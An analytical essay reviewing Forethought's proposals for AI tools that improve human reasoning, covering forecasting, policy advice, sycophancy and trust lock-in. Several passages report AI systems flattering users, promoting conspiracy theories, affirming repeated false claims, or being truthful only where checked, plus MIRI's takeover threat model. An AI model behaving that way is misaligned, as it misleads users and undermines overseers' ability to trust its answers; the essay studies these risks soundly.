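There are good reasons to expect AI to do well at forecasting. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* points out that developers can measure accuracy directly, so automated research should be able to improve forecasting tools without drifting from the truth. Developers can measure it without waiting for future events, by training a model only on text written before a certain date and testing it on what happened next. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a more ambitious version, in which a model is trained on historical data in chronological order and makes forecasts along the way, predicting 2016 after training on everything up to 2015. They concede that this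 might be difficult and might not work well.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" then suggests that trust earned through forecasting could carry over to more controversial questions that are harder to check. This is the weakest step in its argument. A good forecasting record is evidence of knowledge and sound reasoning, which are useful on other questions too. But a system that aims at the truth only where someone will check could earn the same record as one that aims at it everywhere.

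Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of AI systems answer well on every kind of question, 20% answer well only on questions people can check, and 60% answer well on neither. Systems of the first two kinds have a 90% chance of building an excellent forecasting record, and the rest have a 10% chance. The probability that a system with an excellent record is good at everything is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1} \approx 0.43$$

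The record has raised the probability from 20% to 43%, so some extra trust is justified. But no forecasting record, however long, could raise it above 50%, because both kinds of good forecaster would produce the same record. Raising it above 50% requires different evidence, such as how developers trained the system, or how it answered questions that seemed impossible to check at the time but later proved checkable.

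Some forecasts have the same problem. A prediction about the year 2100 will turn out right or wrong, but nobody can use the outcome to correct a model today. Forethought also mentions that forecasts could eventually influence the events they predict. If an AI predicted a bank's collapse and most depositors trusted it, they might cause the collapse by withdrawing their money. Forethought thinks this will become a serious issue only once people trust AI forecasters a great deal.

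### Advice on policy, ethics and strategy

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most ambitious benefit "augmented and automated wisdom." AI social scientists could predict the effects of a policy before a government adopts it, and AI advisers could design better regulations or identify old ones worth repealing. AI might eventually reason better than people about philosophy, ethics and large strategic questions, including how to manage the intelligence explosion itself. It can think faster and more cheaply than people, and it can combine knowledge that now stays within separate groups of experts.

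By 2026, AI was already faster and more widely read than any person, but the gains were very uneven. Developers can train a model to write code by letting it try many solutions and rewarding the ones that run correctly. Mathematics has a similar test, because a computer can check a proof. Philosophy and long-term strategy have no such test, and economics has only slow and noisy ones. If AI improves fastest where feedback is quick, it could accelerate weapons research and software while doing little to improve the judgement people need to handle them. It could also become very good at persuading people, because their reactions provide quick feedback.

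This objection is weaker when later events can test the advice. If an adviser forecasts that a tax will cut emissions by a tenth, a government can score the adviser on the result. But whether the cut is worth the cost to poorer families is partly a moral judgement, which no later event will confirm. General reasoning skills may also transfer between fields, so a model that learns to detect its own mistakes in mathematics might detect some in philosophy, though nobody knows how far this transfer will go.

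Forethought is more worried about "epistemic misalignment" than about slow progress, which would at least be visible. In epistemic misalignment, a powerful reasoning tool steers its users away from the truth in ways they can't detect. Without a reliable measure of quality, developers have to train on a substitute, such as whether people find an answer helpful. But people are poor judges of whether a philosophical argument has clarified something or merely satisfied them, so training on their approval could produce a system that excels at convincing people. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it.

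If a civilisation's advisers get the philosophy wrong, the consequences could be enormous. In Forethought's example, the civilisation hands the universe over to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreats ones that are. The computer engineer Wei Dai has raised a similar concern, arguing that people need to understand what makes philosophical reasoning good before they automate it. Using one AI system to judge another may not help, because the judge's errors could build up over successive rounds of training.

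Community Notes already has a mild version of the problem. X trains one of its note-writing models on what raters previously found helpful. Agreement between raters who usually disagree may have been a good sign of accuracy when people wrote the notes, but a model trained to win that agreement could learn to write what both sides like, whether or not it is accurate. There is no sign that this has happened, and outsiders can still check the notes against their sources, but they would have much less to check in an AI's advice on ethics or grand strategy.

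### Will users choose honest AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that in a competitive market, users' preference for honest, truthful and reliable models will push developers to build them. They acknowledge that this preference is an assumption. The assumption is only partly right, because sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can also attract customers.

OpenAI found this out in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model days after release because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this had probably contributed to the problem. Users had liked the new version in trials before the release, so their first reactions were misleading. The public complaints that followed show that people object to flattery when it is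 obvious.

Less obvious dishonesty can even make an AI more appealing. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants whose AI promoted a conspiracy theory found it more collaborative than did those whose AI argued against the theory, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards. Participants didn't choose between the two systems, but if people choose AI systems partly by how much they trust them, they would have been more likely to choose the misleading one.

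Models on the market still differ greatly in how easily a user can get them to affirm a false claim by repeating it. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test of seven models in which a user kept repeating the same false statement. The most resistant model affirmed it in 0.08% of its responses and the least resistant in 12.3%. Developers can evidently build models that hardly ever give in, but competition hasn't yet forced all of them to do so.

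The ratings on Community Notes are more encouraging. Volunteers in Li and Bakker's experiment rated the AI notes more highly than the human ones and tended to describe them as less biased and better sourced. But they were judging corrections to other people's posts, with the sources in front of them. A person asking a chatbot about their own beliefs has more reason to prefer a pleasant answer and is less likely to check it.

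Competition can reward honesty in AI assistants only when users notice it. Suppose one assistant is right 90% of the time and a more flattering rival is right 80% of the time, but users can check only a tenth of the answers. Users would then see the honest assistant's advantage in about one answer in a hundred, but they would see the rival's charm in every conversation. A drug company that relies on an AI system's chemistry will soon discover its mistakes and pay for a more accurate system, but someone who asks an AI system whether their own side is right about immigration may never discover its mistakes.

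## Why deploy reasoning tools early instead of waiting for superintelligence?

One objection to deploying reasoning tools early is that superintelligence could presumably build better fact-checkers, forecasters and advisers than anyone can today. This is the second half of the "all or nothing" dilemma in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*: other preparation is pointless if superintelligence is misaligned and unnecessary if it is aligned.

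MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that deferring a problem, which they call "punting", is often right, but not always. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand makes a difference only until that AI arrives.

The claim about misaligned superintelligence has serious defenders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied alignment for two decades, puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that training shapes an AI system's behaviour without reliably giving it the goals its developers want, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would treat people as obstacles. But MIRI expects even a well-funded crash programme on alignment to fail. Instead of concluding that everyone should work on alignment and leave the rest to AI, it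 wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that building it would be safe.

A ban would depend on human judgement, because governments would have to recognise the danger before superintelligence existed. Lukas Finnveden, who has written several of Forethought's articles on AI and reasoning, argues more generally that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from people making mistakes, since very few powerful people want one. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), he guesses that the chance of a takeover would fall by more than half if people had well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. This is only one person's estimate, but it points to a flaw in the dilemma, which assumes that how well people reason has no effect on whether superintelligence is aligned.

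### Three reasons not to wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies mostly concern the case in which superintelligence is aligned. They argue first that some challenges will arrive before superintelligence does. AI might be able to damage a society's reasoning, or greatly improve it, before anyone can use AI to manage the disruption. Events since 2025 support this. By 2026 AI could out-argue champion debaters, but nobody had a reliable test of its advice on ethics or long-term strategy.

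Even a short gap could matter. At ten times the normal pace of change,

$$0.5 \text{ years} \times 10 = 5 \text{ years of change}$$

If highly persuasive AI arrived six months before a good defence against it, people would have to deal with five years' worth of new technologies and political crises in the meantime.

Some opportunities also close before superintelligence arrives. Norms set now can last a long time, as the Outer Space Treaty has for nearly 60 years. Politicians need time to learn the background to a decision. And some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of all of it, but whichever country won the race would no longer have a reason to share.

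Reasoning tools could likewise be easier to adopt before people know whose views they will support. Two parties that disagree about immigration might both accept an AI method for weighing the evidence while each expects the results to support its own position. Once the results favor one party, the other has a motive to reject the method.

The last reason not to wait is that early work can change when AI help arrives, what it is like and who gets it. Collecting the right data could bring a useful tool forward by a few months. Developers could build AI advisers that challenge politicians' views, or ones that flatter politicians and serve their narrow interests. If the heads of AI companies were the only people with superintelligent advice, nobody else would be in a good position to hold them to account.

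MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, yet often choose advisers who are loyal or whom they already know. This weakens the reply, because earlier access to AI won't help officials who don't want to hear the answer, though it should help those who want good advice but can't get it in time.

Finnveden had presented much of this argument fourteen months before the paper appeared. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), he considered the objection that AI could solve these problems later, and replied that AI might cause them before it could analyse them. He also argued that bad reasoning might not correct itself, because people need good judgement to notice that their judgement has become poor. For example, some people might ask their AI assistants to protect them from arguments for views they find repugnant, and then might never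 find out if one of those views was correct. The danger is greatest in ethics, where someone who has reflected badly may sincerely approve of how they did it.

### What to do now

Most of the paper's proposals for better reasoning are tools that developers could start building with existing AI and refine as models improve. They include assistants that check claims and arguments in real time, forecasters that outperform people, policy advisers, and tutors that keep politicians informed about the most important issues. MacAskill and Moorhouse think early effort can change which of these tools arrive first, because AI companies have to choose which projects to fund.

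"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" also recommends that developers settle how AI systems should behave in rare but important situations. Suppose a company tells its AI to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. The company needs to decide how sure the AI must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. For everyday advice, the paper suggests standards that discourage sycophancy and have the AI present a range of ethical considerations instead of one ideology.

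MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose giving public servants access to good AI. When the paper appeared, officials in the United States and Britain who did sensitive work couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. The paper suggests that governments relax their rules, sign confidentiality agreements with AI companies and start training staff. This is perhaps its best case for starting early, since much of the delay comes from procedure and unfamiliarity, which better AI wouldn't remove. But some of the rules protect secrets, so governments would need secure systems before relaxing them.

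Governments also have to notice that an intelligence explosion has begun. If each advance is modest, there may never be an obvious moment to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers.

A simple model shows what that would mean. If AI did a share $a$ of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would speed up by a factor of

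$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

Automating half the work would double the speed, but a tenfold speed-up would require automating 90%. In this model, the trigger would give some warning, though perhaps not much if automation advanced quickly.

How close the world is to the trigger depends on what one measures. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from below 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). But this isn't the share of labour that Claude has replaced, because people still supervise the work it leads, and it can do much of the labour on projects that people lead. The estimate also covers only one company.

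Other measures give different results. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, so a trigger based on code would already have gone off there. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August the company didn't believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. A trigger that leaves room for this much disagreement won't solve the problem MacAskill and Moorhouse designed it for. Governments would have to agree in advance on what to measure and who should measure it.

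### Five tools for collective reasoning

The paper gives each tool only a phrase. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lizka Vaintrob and Oly Sourbut later worked out five designs in more detail in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025):

- Community notes for everything would add context to misleading material anywhere on the internet, if readers with different views were likely to find it helpful.
- Rhetoric highlighting would mark sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent their sources.
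- Reliability tracking would show how often a public figure's past claims, predictions and promises had held up.
- Epistemic virtue evaluations would test AI systems for bias, sycophancy, manipulation and overconfidence.
- Provenance tracing would let a reader follow a claim back to the original evidence.

Their estimate for rhetoric highlighting shows how cost affects who could use such a tool. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each, reads 600 sentences. If the software makes five calls to an AI model for each sentence, and each call uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the total is

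$$600 \times 5 \times 1{,}000 = 3{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

Analyzing an hour's worth of reading would cost at least a dollar and possibly hundreds at December 2025 prices, which is too much for most people to pay for every hour they read. But one analysis can serve every reader of the same text, so even a $100 analysis would cost only one cent per reader if 10,000 people used it.

Persuading people to use the tools may be harder than paying for them. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors think the tools would do the most good if they reached many people, but that most people wouldn't look for them. They suggest building the tools into websites and browsers people already use, or selling them to experts whose work informs everyone else. Few people look at weather satellite data, for instance, but nearly everyone benefits from the forecasts based on it.

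They expect most of the benefit to come from changing how people behave when others can check on them. A politician who knows that voters can easily look up broken promises has a reason to make fewer of them. This works only if enough voters care. Politicians with bad records would also have a reason to attack the tracker or set up a friendlier one.

### Could the effects go either way?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI's effect on reasoning to be positive overall. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, published in April 2026, says the effect could be positive or negative. Forethought's researchers may simply disagree, since Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar, not MacAskill and Moorhouse, wrote the later article.

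Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar argue mainly that good and bad reasoning both reinforce themselves. People with good information and tools can more easily recognise better ones, while people with bad ones find it harder to see what is wrong, particularly if someone is trying to mislead them. AI adds new feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can carry over. Early AI systems also shape what users expect, and therefore what companies can sell them.

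Other forces work in the opposite direction. People lose trust in bad sources and find new ways to check them, and anyone who wants to deceive a whole society needs many willing helpers. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar think AI could weaken both safeguards, because it could change things faster than people adapt and replace human helpers who might refuse.

The case for acting early is much stronger if reinforcement outweighs correction. As an invented example, suppose an early project makes a society's reasoning one point better than it would otherwise have been, and feedback multiplies that advantage by a constant factor each year. After ten years, the advantage grows to about 6.2 points if the factor is 1.2, but shrinks to about 0.1 points if it is 0.8.

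Nobody has measured the multiplier. The evidence is mostly historical examples, such as the Scientific Revolution and, in the opposite direction, cults that cut members off from sceptical relatives. These examples show that such feedback exists, but not that it usually outweighs other influences. The article also mentions Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as propaganda states. Neither lasted, although it took a war to end Nazi Germany. Finnveden acknowledged in 2024 that the argument for lasting effects was weaker than the argument that AI's influence on reasoning would be important.

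### Will today's tools become obsolete?

If AI is about to automate research, a tool that now takes a team two years to build may soon take a few weeks. Finnveden expected much of the work that improves AI reasoning in the short run to stop mattering after a couple of years. One reason is the "bitter lesson" of AI research: methods built on human expertise tend to lose to general methods that use more computing power. The other is that large companies will improve many of the same abilities for commercial reasons.

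*AI for AI for Epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden, April 2026) argues that some of the necessary work will still take human time, even though anyone with enough computing power may eventually be able to build strong tools quickly. People have to get used to a tool and decide whether to trust it. Some data, such as records of how researchers discuss a problem, has to come from people as they work.

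The reply in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" suggests a division of labour. As an invented example, suppose a government's new advisory tool needs a year of research, then a year for officials to approve it, train staff and learn when to trust it. During the explosion, AI does the research ten times faster, but the officials work at their usual speed while the world changes ten times faster than normal.

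| Work finished before the explosion | Time still needed | Change in the world meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 months | 11 years |
| The research | 12 months | 10 years |
| Approval, training and trust | 1.2 months | 1 year |

Doing the human work early saves ten years' worth of change, compared with one year's worth for doing the research early. This supports starting with public servants' access and staff training, and suggests that the case for perfecting today's software is weak. But the two can't be completely separated, because officials need some tool to practise with. The table's comparison also depends on approval of the old tool and trust in it carrying over to its replacement, which may be a very different system.

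Some technical work may also stay useful. Finnveden favoured tests of forecasting ability, which can guide developers for years, and research into training models on text in date order. A company has to choose date-order training before a large training run begins, and it is unlikely to risk an expensive model on a method nobody has tried on smaller ones.

### Trust lock-in

An early tool could also do lasting harm if people come to rely on one that doesn't deserve their trust, or keep using a mediocre one after better tools exist. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden call this "trust lock-in". The maker might be trying to manipulate people, but an ordinary commercial motive could be enough. For example, a company could sell an adviser that praises itself and disparages its rivals, and the people who trusted it most would be the least likely to check its claims.

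This objection and part of the case for acting early both assume that early reputations last. Finnveden argued that a trustworthy organisation should start soon because a long track record could give it a semi-permanent advantage, but a bad tool could keep such an advantage too. If early reputations don't last, trust lock-in is less of a threat, but starting early also achieves less.

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden reply that some tool will come first anyway, so people who worry about lock-in shouldn't leave building it to people who don't. They also doubt that building tools sooner makes bad lock-in more likely. The first point is a good reason for careful developers to compete. The second is less convincing, because earlier tools will usually be worse, and people rushed into using them could form lasting habits before anyone knows how to judge the tools.

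The risk of deploying early depends on the task. Forecasting tools are fairly safe, because anyone can check their forecasts against what happened. A tool that rules on disputed political claims is riskier, because users can't check its rulings in the same way. But waiting to deploy such a tool is also risky. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think responsible organisations are more likely to have. Once automation makes computing power the main requirement, irresponsible organisations could build a convincing rival just as easily.

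The best protection "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" proposes is to make tools open to inspection, so outsiders can examine how a tool reaches its answers and measure how it behaves. This also favours starting early, because auditors need time to develop their methods and earn trust. Inspection would help less with questions where nobody knows what a good answer looks like.

### Who is building and using them?

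Adoption has been uneven, with AI-written notes on X the clearest success. They fit the prediction in *Design Sketches* that tools would spread most easily through platforms people already use. The other designs were less advanced when the sketches appeared in December 2025. There were prototypes for tracking reliability and early versions of the technology for assessing rhetoric, but nobody had made rhetoric assessment a smooth part of reading. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden wrote in April 2026 that developers could already build several very useful tools but hadn't done so.

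By August 2024, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy had paid the company FutureSearch to develop tests of AI forecasting, and the forecasting platform Metaculus was running a series of contests only for AI systems. These projects help people identify good forecasters, but they don't show that governments use the forecasts.

Another problem is that the organisations that can afford to build the best tools may not have the best motives. X, for example, runs the most productive AI note-writers and also decides how its system selects notes. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden suggest that smaller organisations with better incentives could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which would cost less than building their own and would give larger companies a reason to improve their tools.
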